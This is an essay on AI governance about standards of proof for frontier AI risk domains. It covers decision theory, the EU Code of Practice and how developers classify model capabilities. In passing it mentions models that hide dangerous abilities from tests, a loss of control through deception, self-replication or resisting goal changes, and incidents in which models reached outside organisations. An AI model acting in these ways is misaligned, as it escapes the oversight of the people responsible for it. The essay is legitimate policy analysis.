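# Should every AI risk be judged by the same standard of proof? The institutional case and its tests

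## What a single evidential standard would mean, and the reasons given for it

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could cause large-scale harm. They sort the tests into risk domains, which are classes of harm assessed separately, such as biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control (a model acting in ways its operators can no longer direct or stop) and the manipulation of people. Test results alone seldom settle whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict, so someone has to judge this in each domain. Usually the developer decides under its own safety policy, but increasingly a regulator who reads the developer's reasoning also makes this judgment. Restriction may mean extra safeguards, access for selected customers only, or no release.

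The evidential standard, or standard of proof, is how strong evidence must be before the decision-maker accepts a claim such as "this model lacks the capability". Courts apply several standards, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes how some theorists express them as probabilities. On this view, a civil claim succeeds above 0.5, a criminal conviction needs something like 0.95, and an intermediate American standard, "clear and convincing evidence", requires about 0.75 to 0.8. AI governance has no settled set of standards like this, and it remains open whether a claim about biological weapons and a claim about manipulation should meet the same one.

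### Burden, error, and the difficulty of proving an absence

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. An inconclusive test counts against release if the developer must show that the model is safe, but the model can be released on the same result if the evaluator must show that it is dangerous. The decision-maker can err by clearing a dangerous model (a false negative) or by restricting a safe one (a false positive).

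Showing that a model lacks a capability (ruling it out) is much harder than showing that the model has it (ruling it in). Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argued that tests establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound, because someone may always find a better way to draw out the ability. In their cybersecurity example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a type of memory error, in one benchmark. When another team gave the same model better tools and prompts, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them over repeated attempts.

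That argument can be pushed too far, because a clean test result is sometimes strong evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how strong that evidence is, which depends on how often the harm would appear if the model were unsafe. A run of 520 prompts without a failure is strong evidence if an unsafe model would misbehave on one prompt in a hundred, but almost no evidence if it would misbehave on one in ten thousand. The calculation covers only how often a given test procedure produces harm, so Barnett and Thiergart's point still holds for abilities that only an untried procedure would reveal.

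### The argument for a burden on developers

In 2023, many people who worked on model testing assumed that a model was safe unless evaluators found something wrong with it. Akash Wasil argued against this assumption in a post that year, *Shifting the burden of proof*. Wasil argued that the possible harm, up to the permanent disempowerment of humanity, is far larger than the benefit of having safe AI a few years sooner, and that tests may miss dangerous abilities, especially in a model with an incentive to hide them. Wasil also argued that developers are better placed than outside auditors to produce the evidence because they have more money, expertise and access. As an example, Wasil cited the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires drug companies to do the research before they can sell a drug.

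*Affirmative safety* (2024) developed the idea into a scheme for regulators. A developer would have to make a positive case that each risk stays below a limit set by the regulator, using evidence from the model's behaviour, internal workings and training. This burden has since entered company policy. A version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy quoted in MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* commits the company to an "affirmative case" that a model is sufficiently far from a dangerous threshold.

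The developer can bear the burden of proof for every risk while the standard of proof still varies. *Affirmative safety* puts the burden on the developer in every category, but the limits it gives as illustrations range from 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, through 1 in 10,000 for misinformation, to 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. These limits also don't specify how sure anyone must be that the developer has kept within them. Wasil's post mentions proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" but concedes that nobody yet had concrete answers about what evidence would meet that standard. Until somebody supplies those answers, the developer's burden could amount to anything from a formality to a ban, depending on how demanding the standard is.

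### Three meanings of "uniform"

People who ask for uniform treatment of AI risks may want any of three things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

A uniform procedure requires the same steps, forms of evidence and reporting duties in every domain. It does not set a common level of confidence, so two domains can follow the same procedure and reach very different degrees of certainty.

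In the strict sense, a single evidential standard is a uniform confidence level, which requires the same degree of certainty for every risk, however serious an error would be. Reaching that certainty can take very different amounts of testing. Kaur calculates how many prompts without a harmful response would shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 100, taking the acceptable harm rate to be half the dangerous one. It takes 915 prompts if the dangerous rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight public test suites in Kaur's audit has 2,100 prompts.

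A common risk scale measures expected harm in the same unit for every domain and derives the evidence required in each from that measure. The required confidence still differs by domain, but one rule sets it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to build such a scale for misuse. They multiply the number of attacks per year by the probability that an attack succeeds and by the harm a successful attack does. For cyber, they anchored the estimate to real losses of about 500 billion dollars a year worldwide, with an interval from 100 billion to a trillion, which gave them a floor. For biology, they listed the missing evidence and put no number on the total, because sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that there is no record against which to check any of the three terms. For AI systems that automate AI research, they dropped expected harm and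 proposed a different trigger, progress at five times the usual rate for at least three months. A common scale is coherent in principle, but the most direct attempt at one did not produce a single measure that covers all three domains.

### The case for different cut-offs

The argument against a uniform confidence level comes from decision theory and is short. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, given all the evidence. Clearing the model risks a false negative, with an expected loss of *p* × C_fn, where C_fn is the cost of that error. Restricting it risks a false positive, with an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × C_fp. Restriction is the better choice when clearing has the larger expected loss, which is to say when

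*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

Legal theorists have long used this formula. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 0.9. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. In *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, Günther (2026) defends setting the threshold by expected loss. Kaur derives the same rule for AI testing. The worse a missed danger is relative to a needless restriction, the lower the probability of danger at which the decision-maker should restrict a model. A low threshold for danger therefore sets a high standard of proof for safety. If the threshold is 1%, a model passes only if the decision-maker is at least 99% sure it is safe.

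An example shows what a uniform cut-off can cost. Every figure in it is illustrative, and the costs are in arbitrary units.

| | Biological weapons | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false negative (C_fn) | 1,000 | 20 |
| Cost of a false positive (C_fp) | 10 | 10 |
| Cut-off from the formula | about 1% | 33% |
| Probability that the model is dangerous | 5% | 20% |
| Decision and expected loss, tailored cut-offs | restrict, 9.5 | clear, 4 |
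| Decision and expected loss, uniform 10% cut-off | clear, 50 | restrict, 8 |

With a cut-off tailored to each domain, expected losses total 13.5. A uniform cut-off of 10% reverses both decisions and raises the total to 58. No single cut-off can give the right decision in both domains here, because it would have to be both below 5% and above 20%.

The example's conclusions depend on its assumed cost figures. In biology, restriction remains the better choice unless the cost of a false negative falls below 190. In manipulation, restriction becomes the better choice once that cost passes 40, twice the assumed figure, so two officials who accept the formula but disagree about this one number can reach opposite decisions. The assumed figure of 20 may be too low. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 experts, placed false information in the same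 highest-severity cluster as weapons and cyberattacks. False information and manipulation differ, but they overlap enough to cast doubt on a fiftyfold gap in cost between biology and manipulation.

The formula also fails when the possible harm is extreme. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), notes that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe makes the severity term look infinite. An infinite severity term would reduce the cut-off to zero, so no model could ever pass. The paper concludes that risk assessment must be rigorous and specific to its context, which is a reason against both a uniform standard and mechanical use of the cost ratio.

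The available evidence also varies from risk to risk, as costs do. Barnett and Thiergart's earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), lists the assumptions behind any negative test result: that evaluators have thought of every route to harm, that the test tasks stand in well for the real ones, and that the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability. For misuse by people, evaluators may be able to defend these assumptions, because they need only do better than the attackers. A model acting on its own offers no such human comparison, and Barnett and Thiergart see no present way to show that its full ability has been drawn out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) still grouped AI-enabled hacking, biological attack and loss of control together as risks with unclear but growing evidence. The evidence on hacking has since become stronger than that on the others. By April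 2026, as Anterola and colleagues record, two models had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and biology has no comparable end-to-end test. A single confidence level would therefore be attainable in some domains but not, for now, in others.

### Who has argued for one standard

No prominent work argues at length that all AI risk domains should meet one level of proof, and the opposite view mostly appears as an assumption, as in *Affirmative safety*, where the limits vary by domain. Anterola and colleagues come closest to making the institutional case, but they want common minimum standards across companies, not across domains. They worry that outsiders cannot verify or compare companies' thresholds, and that a company with weak or vague thresholds puts pressure on its competitors to match it. Only part of this argument applies across domains. Two companies that assess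 biological risk face the same possible harm, so a difference between their standards is hard to justify, but biological risk and manipulation may involve different harms, which could justify different standards.

The debate is explicit in criminal law. In *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* (2024), Lewis Ross asks why petty theft and war crimes should share one standard. He considers the arguments that equality before the law requires it and that the public would treat convictions under a lower standard as second-class, but finds neither decisive. Some countries try serious crimes before a jury and minor ones before a judge alone, and this has not ruined confidence in their courts. But Ross also rejects a standard set only by the harm that wrong verdicts would cause, because it could make murder easier to prove than shoplifting if murderers were likely enough to reoffend.

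This objection has less force against AI regulators. Ross's reason is that a conviction blames someone, and a community should not blame a person on weak evidence just because acquittal would be risky. *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* contrasts punishment with quarantine, which may be acceptable at a 50% chance of infection when the disease is deadly and spreads fast. Restricting a model is much more like quarantine, because the precaution can make sense even if nobody is guilty of anything. The case for uniformity therefore still has to outweigh the cost argument.

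### The institutional case

Supporters of a single standard accept the arithmetic but dispute the assumption that a disinterested official will know what is at stake, estimate the probability honestly and apply the right cut-off. They give four reasons for a single standard, each a claim about how institutions behave that evidence could refute.

The first reason given for a single standard is legibility, the claim that officials and the public understand and compare decisions better under one standard than under several. A regulator who read that a risk was "acceptable" in each of four domains would know that the word meant the same in each, which it need not at present. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how developers judge marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, but choose different baselines, so that total risk can rise gradually without anyone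 noticing. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports the view that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and governments should be able to enforce them. The legibility claim fails if readers under a single standard still cannot tell how sure the developer was, or if they cope well with several standards. Ross offers slight evidence that they do cope well, which is that people speak of civil cases as "proven" much as they do of criminal ones.

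A single standard should also discourage reclassification, in which a developer moves a risk, capability or result into a category with lighter demands. When cut-offs differ between domains, a developer gains by filing a finding under the domain with the laxer one, and equal cut-offs would remove that advantage. The motive is plausible, since the threshold survey warns that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a limit. This reason would be weaker if developers could escape a uniform standard just as easily by moving a risk off the list altogether, or if regulators with graded standards had found other ways to prevent reclassification.

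A single standard is meant to make external evaluators, the independent bodies that test models or check developers' evidence, more consistent. An evaluator could learn one standard and apply it everywhere, and two evaluators reviewing the same evidence would agree more often. Barnett and Thiergart's distinction between misuse and autonomy already casts doubt on this. If evaluators can repeat the same steps in every domain but cannot be equally confident in the results, the argument supports only a uniform procedure.

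The last reason is legal and practical. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already lists its four specified systemic risks together. A single standard would therefore fit rules that companies have signed, while separate standards would need a new justification. This argument holds only if the Code sets a common level of confidence for all four risks. If it prescribes common steps but leaves that level open, it is not a precedent for a uniform standard in the strict sense.

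### Strict for all, or lenient for all

Someone who accepts all four reasons still has to choose how strict the standard should be. Legibility, consistent audits and resistance to relabelling don't help with that choice, because they support a uniform 1% cut-off and a uniform 33% cut-off equally. The choice affects who is harmed by mistakes. Mistakes under a strict standard, which sets a low cut-off for danger, harm developers and everyone who would have benefited from a model that was in fact safe, while mistakes under a lenient standard harm the victims of an attack, most of whom had no part in the decision and did not use the model.

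In the illustrative example, a uniform cut-off of 1% restricts the model in both domains, for a total expected loss of 17.5, which is 4 more than with tailored cut-offs. A uniform cut-off of 33% clears the model in both, for an expected loss of 54. A compromise of 10% does worse than either, with an expected loss of 58, because it is too lenient for biology and too strict for manipulation. On these figures, a single standard should be set for the most dangerous domain, and the institutional reasons for having one then need to outweigh only a small loss.

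That advantage shrinks as the list of risks grows. Each additional domain that resembles manipulation adds 4 to the extra loss from a strict standard. With ten such domains, the extra loss reaches 40, about the same as the 40.5 that a lenient standard adds in biology alone.

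## The EU Code of Practice: four risks under one procedure

The argument that a single standard would fit rules companies have already signed depends on one document, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts led nine months of drafting, and the European Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies the same steps to four risks, but it does not specify how sure a company must be that each risk is acceptable.

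### A voluntary route to a legal duty

Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires companies to assess and mitigate the "systemic risks" of their most advanced general-purpose models. A risk counts as systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread harm on a large scale across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed the duty would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

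The Code gives these companies one way to show that they comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a non-profit's online edition of the text, signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that refuses to sign must still meet every obligation in Article 55 and show compliance by other means. *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* records that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic committed to signing in July 2025 and that Meta refused. Even if the Code set one level of confidence for every risk, Meta would not have agreed to it.

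The final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, names four "specified systemic risks":

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or more damaging;
- loss of control, which may arise from deception, self-replication or resistance to changes in a model's goals;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
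- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers.

The list covers both misuse by people and a model acting on its own, a distinction Barnett and Thiergart draw. Manipulation poses another difficulty, because it may work on people who never notice it.

### What a signatory owes for all four

A signatory has to identify these four risks for every model it assesses, however unlikely it thinks they are (Measure 2.1), so it cannot drop manipulation because its model seems harmless. Other risks, such as those to privacy, non-discrimination or public mental health, stay in the assessment only if the signatory's own review finds that they are systemic. The signatory may still have some choice about how it classifies a problem. If a chatbot makes lonely users dependent on it, the signatory might classify this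 as a risk to public mental health and then conclude that the risk is not systemic.

Each of the four risks then goes through five kinds of analysis (Commitment 3). The company gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as incident records and interviews with experts. It tests the model, partly with open-ended tests meant to catch unexpected abilities. It maps how harm could come about and estimates how probable and severe that harm would be. It also monitors the model after release.

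To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company must define risk tiers, levels of capability that trigger further safeguards. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached (Measure 4.1). A company may use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but only for risks outside the list of four. OpenAI, for example, is a signatory, so it must define measurable tiers for manipulation even though its public safety framework sets none.

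The company applies its tiers with a safety margin to allow for error. It may go ahead only if it determines that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The burden of proof is therefore the same in every domain and falls on the company, although the company is also the first to judge whether it has met it.

The chapter sets one quality standard for the full tests behind these decisions (Appendix 3.1). Results must be accurate within the test setting (internal validity) and a fair guide to behaviour outside it (external validity), and other researchers must be able to reproduce them. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and the chapter gives 20 business days as an adequate testing period for most risks. Independent external evaluators must normally test the model too.

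Signatories put all of this in a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these duties. The report must include a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable, the safety margins used and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail (Measure 7.2). It must also give the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each, and compare the risks with and without safeguards (Measure 7.3). The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market.

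The shared format helps officials who have to read these reports. They know where to find the justification for each risk and which evidence should support it, and can notice if something is missing. This is part of the legibility that supporters of a single standard hope for, and the Code provides it without setting a common level of confidence.

### What may differ from risk to risk

The chapter sets no common level of confidence for the safety margin, though that is the obvious place for one. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and must reflect three kinds of uncertainty, none of which the chapter quantifies: the risk may grow after the assessment, the tests may understate the model's abilities, and the safeguards may fail.

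Suppose a company sets its biology tier at a score of 60 on a test of laboratory skills and its manipulation tier at 60 on a test of persuasion. Because it worries more about biology, it treats the biology tier as reached at 40 and the manipulation tier as reached at 55. A model that scores 50 on both tests then triggers new safeguards for biology but not for manipulation. Under the rule, the company could defend both margins as appropriate. It could also defend a 20-point margin in each domain if it could justify that much caution about manipulation.

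A wide margin has the same effect as a low cut-off in the cost formula, because the company restricts the model at a lower probability of danger. But the three uncertainties in the chapter concern how wrong the assessment might be, not how bad the harm would be. Severity affects the margin only through the word "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk. This definition permits a wider margin for worse harms but does not clearly require one.

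Companies may also express their estimates as a verbal score such as "moderate" or "critical", a grid that combines a rough probability with a rough impact, or a numerical range of probabilities and losses in euros (Measure 3.4). In the same Model Report, a company could give a range in euros for cyber risk and a score of "moderate" for manipulation, and both entries would satisfy the rule. The AI Office could not tell from them which risk was larger, or which estimate the company trusted more.

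The quality standard for tests also applies differently to different risks. The glossary states that demonstrating internal validity "will differ for different systemic risks", and lists large samples, statistical tests, repeated runs and blind grading as possible methods. This is sensible, since nobody can run the same experiment on a population's beliefs as on a piece of software, but it means that "valid" evidence can be much stronger in one domain than in another.

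Two of the chapter's recitals, the opening statements that guide interpretation, bear on how demanding an assessment should be. Recital 3 makes the degree of scrutiny, particularly the level of detail in documents and reports, proportionate to the risk. Recital 7 invokes the precautionary principle for risks on which scientific data are missing or poor. For manipulation, the two may support opposite conclusions. A company that thinks the harm is modest can cite proportionality to justify a lighter assessment, while a critic can cite the weak data to argue for more caution. Recital 7 gives the critic limited support, however, because the only consequence it draws is that companies should take future trends into account when they identify risks, and signatories must identify these four risks anyway.

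In one area, the reporting of serious incidents, the chapter does grade its demands by severity. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment (Measure 9.3). The drafters were evidently willing to write a numerical scale when they had one, but they gave no scale or figure for the strength of proof.

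### How the list changed in drafting

The AI Office published the first draft on 14 November 2024 (CSIS, *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*), and its list of risks immediately drew criticism. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, objected that the draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over current harms to fundamental rights for which evidence already existed (CDT 2024). The complaint was partly about evidence, since the drafters were prioritising risks that would be severe if real, and CDT wanted more weight given to documented ones.

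The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, listed five risks: the four in the final text, with loss of control called "loss of human oversight", and large-scale illegal discrimination. Some of the considerations it gave for choosing them concerned the harm, such as whether it could spread quickly or be impossible to reverse. The practical considerations were whether major international frameworks recognised the risk and whether model developers could assess it. A risk could therefore be listed partly because methods existed to measure it, which has little bearing on how much proof it needs.

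The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, removed discrimination. Its drafters said they wanted to concentrate on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They still considered some other risks serious, but thought that other parts of the AI Act, or laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act, dealt with them better. CDT replied in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the AI Act itself gives discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of the risks at issue.

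The drafts also changed what companies had to do about the listed risks:

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed risks | Five | Four | Four |
| Risks that need tiers | Every risk the company identifies | The four; optional for others | The four; other criteria allowed elsewhere if tiers are unsuitable |
| Tier that each of these risks must have | One at which the risk is unacceptable | One at which the risk is unacceptable | One that the model has not reached |
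| Scale for tiers | Fixed and comparable across companies, where possible | No common scale | No common scale |

The change to the scale matters most for the institutional case. The drafters dropped the "fixed and comparable scale", which would have made companies' judgments easier to compare, because it contradicted the freedom they had given companies to define tiers in different ways. Even that scale would not have set a single standard of proof for all risks. It concerned comparison between companies, so it could have given every developer the same biology tiers and the same manipulation tiers without making the proof in biology match the proof in manipulation.

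Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* separately protested against making tiers optional for unlisted risks, and described the range of risks left outside the compulsory rule as "shockingly broad". The largest difference in treatment in the final Code is indeed between the four risks and all the others, and it comes from a decision about which law should handle which harm.

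The third draft also came closest to setting a standard of proof for a particular risk, manipulation. As a guide, a risk of harmful manipulation existed if nobody could rule out, "without reasonable doubt", that the model would enable manipulative or deceptive techniques banned elsewhere in EU law. The other three risks had no such test. If the standard of proof should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, this looks backwards, since the demanding test applied to manipulation and not to nuclear or biological weapons. But the test governed only whether the risk existed, not whether it was acceptable. The final text omits the test.

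Two more changes between the third draft and the final text moved away from measurement. For the listed risks, the third draft required companies to use their best efforts to express estimates as quantitative indicators, while the final text allows estimates in words. The third draft also required companies to include a "sufficiently wide" margin for empirical uncertainty when judging whether safeguards would work. The final text applies the margin to the whole decision on acceptability, but requires only that it be appropriate.

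### Whether equal listing means equal proof

The final text still offers support for a uniform confidence level. The chapter applies the word "acceptable" to all four risks without giving it a different meaning for each. Tiers are compulsory only for these four, which could suggest that they form a class deserving the same treatment. Recital 1 also contains something that resembles a common standard of proof. Without distinguishing between risks, it states that companies will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless they can show by simpler means that a risk is "conclusively ruled out".

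Recital 1 offers the best of these arguments, but the phrase only describes when a company may use a less advanced method. The third draft had a similar rule, under which a simple test was enough if it showed "without reasonable doubt" that a model lacked the relevant capability. A company that uses state-of-the-art methods has to show that the risk is acceptable, which is different and usually easier. If release depended on conclusively ruling out each risk, few advanced models could pass, because it is hard to prove that a capability is absent.

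The shared word "acceptable" is weak support too, because the rule for applying it requires a margin appropriate for the individual risk. That requirement would add nothing if every risk needed the same margin. The common quality standard for tests does not imply a common level of certainty either. A test can be accurate and reproducible and still be weak evidence about a rare failure, as Kaur's calculations showed.

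The drafters chose the four risks because they thought this part of the AI Act was the right place to deal with them. They never claimed that the four were equally severe or equally easy to test. In both the second and third drafts, they stated as principles that measures should be stricter for "uncertain risks of severe harm" and should differentiate between types of risk where applicable. The final chapter does not reprint those principles in full, but recital 3 keeps the idea of proportionality.

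The list therefore supports a uniform procedure, but it neither provides a precedent for a uniform confidence level nor forbids one. A signatory could write into its safety framework that it must be 95% sure about every risk. If it chose a lenient figure, the AI Office could object that the margin was not appropriate for biological weapons. A strict figure would be easier to defend, although another company could cite proportionality to resist having to match it for manipulation.

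The Code also does not set a common risk scale, though one of its rules seems to require something like it. A company must determine that each systemic risk is acceptable and that the overall systemic risk is too. To add up the four risks, it would need to express them in one unit, and the chapter provides neither a unit nor a method for adding them. Anterola and colleagues could not build such a measure either, so the drafters may have had little choice.

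### The exemption for "similarly safe" models

The common procedure has an exception, which a company can claim for one risk at a time. A new model qualifies if it is "similarly safe or safer" with regard to that risk when compared with an older model, the safe reference model (Appendix 2). The company must foresee no materially different route to harm. The new model must score no higher than the old one, within a negligible margin of error, on short tests of general ability and of abilities specific to that risk, although the company may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Finally, no known difference between the two models, and no other reasonable ground, may suggest a material increase in the risk.

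Suppose a company releases a small model that is no better than its predecessor on any of these tests. For each risk where the comparison holds, the company may skip independent external evaluation and need not give outside evaluators free access to monitor that risk after release. But if later incidents gave reasonable grounds to think the predecessor's cyber risk unacceptable, the predecessor does not qualify as a safe reference for cyber offence, and the company must still arrange outside cyber tests. The comparison also exempts the company from updating the Model Report every six months, but only if the model is similarly safe for every risk the company has identified.

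The purpose is to avoid repeating work, which is reasonable for a minor variant of a well-tested model. The problem is which older models can serve as a reference. One route requires the older model to have completed the full assessment and the AI Office to have received its Model Report. The other requires only that the model was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, that the company knows enough about it, and that there are no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. This second route in effect shifts the burden of proof, because a lack of evidence of danger is enough. Akash Wasil criticised much the same assumption in 2023.

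The shift matters most where there has been little testing. If nobody has tested an older model thoroughly for manipulative abilities, nobody is likely to have reasonable grounds for alarm, and a company can rely on that model's clean record to show that its new model is safe. An older model could also serve as a safe reference before it has met the Act's requirements itself, because companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

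In the third draft, the drafters warned that too broad a definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole", and asked for critical comments. Their definition covered only models derived directly from an older one, for example by fine-tuning, and the older model had to have gone through the Code's process. The final definition is broader because it no longer requires direct derivation and admits models that predate the chapter. It is stricter in one respect, because it adds tests specific to each risk where the third draft relied on general benchmarks.

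This exemption lets a company seek lighter demands for a risk by arguing that its model is similar to an old one, without moving the risk into another category. A single standard might prevent reclassification, but the company could still make this argument if all four risks had the same confidence level. Limits on which models may serve as references would do more to prevent such arguments than a single standard would.

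### Enforcement since August 2026

During the Code's first year, no regulator could penalise anyone under Article 55. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who reminded developers on 11 September that the Commission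 could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

Regnier was answering a question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, links the requests to two cases from the summer in which the companies' models gained access to outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

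The subjects Virkkunen named are all part of the common procedure. As of early December 2026, the AI Office appears to have published nothing on what makes a risk acceptable, how wide a safety margin should be or where a tier should lie. The closest publication is the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from late October on who inside a company should be responsible for managing risk. It interprets that part of the Code by its wording, context and purpose, and considers the EU's general principle of proportionality. Applying the same method to the safety margin would probably favour margins that vary with the risk.

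Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Office is enforcing the rules using definitions that it hardly controls and cannot easily compare. Companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and Martino Lena contends that nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The criticism is slightly too strong, because the Code requires signatories to justify their tiers and detail their safety margins. But a company can do both without stating how confident it is that a model falls below a tier.

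The AI Office could close this gap without amending the Code, because the chapter requires companies to read it together with any guidance the Office issues. That guidance could require a company to state its confidence for each risk and justify any differences. This would give officials most of the comparability they now lack, without requiring the same level of confidence for every risk.

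## "Cannot rule out": how Anthropic and OpenAI classified models in biology, cyber and AI research

When tests don't settle whether a model has a dangerous capability, Anthropic and OpenAI tend to write that they "cannot rule out" the capability. Supporters of a single standard hope that shared wording would let officials compare domains, and this phrase is a partial test of that hope. An official who reads the phrase should be able to tell how strong the evidence was and what the company will do next.

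Both companies attach safeguards to capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the list was different before 2025). Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied its thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are packages of safeguards. ASL-3 was the first level with strict controls on weapons-related use.

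### Biology: precaution without proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under ASL-3, which it had not applied to any earlier model. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company explained that it had ruled out the need for these safeguards for every previous model but could no longer do so for this one. It had not established that the model needed them.

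In one of the tests behind the decision, people without specialist training drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. According to the model's system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model), those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would mean significant extra risk. The result was below both thresholds, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule the risk out. The error margins help to explain why. Each average had a margin of 13 percentage points, so with both at their extremes, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3.

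Anthropic's policy had required an affirmative case for safety since October 2024, so an inconclusive result counted against the model, and this decided its classification. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, produced a 1.7-fold improvement and did not receive the ASL-3 safeguards.

OpenAI made its first High classification in biology on 17 July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the threshold for High, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI still reasons this way. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, each with an "indicative" threshold based on expert performance.

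| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge of weapons-related lab work | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds after the adjustment in the last column, and OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as High. OpenAI acknowledged that two of the three tests may be saturated (no longer able to separate stronger models from weaker ones) and that laboratory studies with real novices might change the conclusion. It did not say how many of the four scores would have had to fall below their thresholds to rule out the capability.

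### Counting refusals as successes

OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal during a test doesn't show whether the model could have answered. OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper bound on the score. This choice favours false positives over false negatives.

The choice changed one result in the table. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra falls below the threshold if refusals count as failures and well above it if they count as successes. The two scores differ by 16 of the 60 questions. A milder method leaves refusals out, which gives Astra 38 correct answers out of 44, or 86%, still above the threshold. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra for OpenAI, used this method for its own scores. Neither leaving refusals out nor counting them as successes is exact, because the questions a model refuses may be harder than the ones it answers.

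The upper bound also becomes less informative as safety training improves. A model that refused every question would score 100%, so the method could never clear it. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores to safety training rather than greater ability.

For the Critical threshold in biology, which concerns help to experts who want to create a new threat, OpenAI avoids the problem by also testing a "helpful-only" version of the model that has not learned to refuse. It used four prediction tasks:

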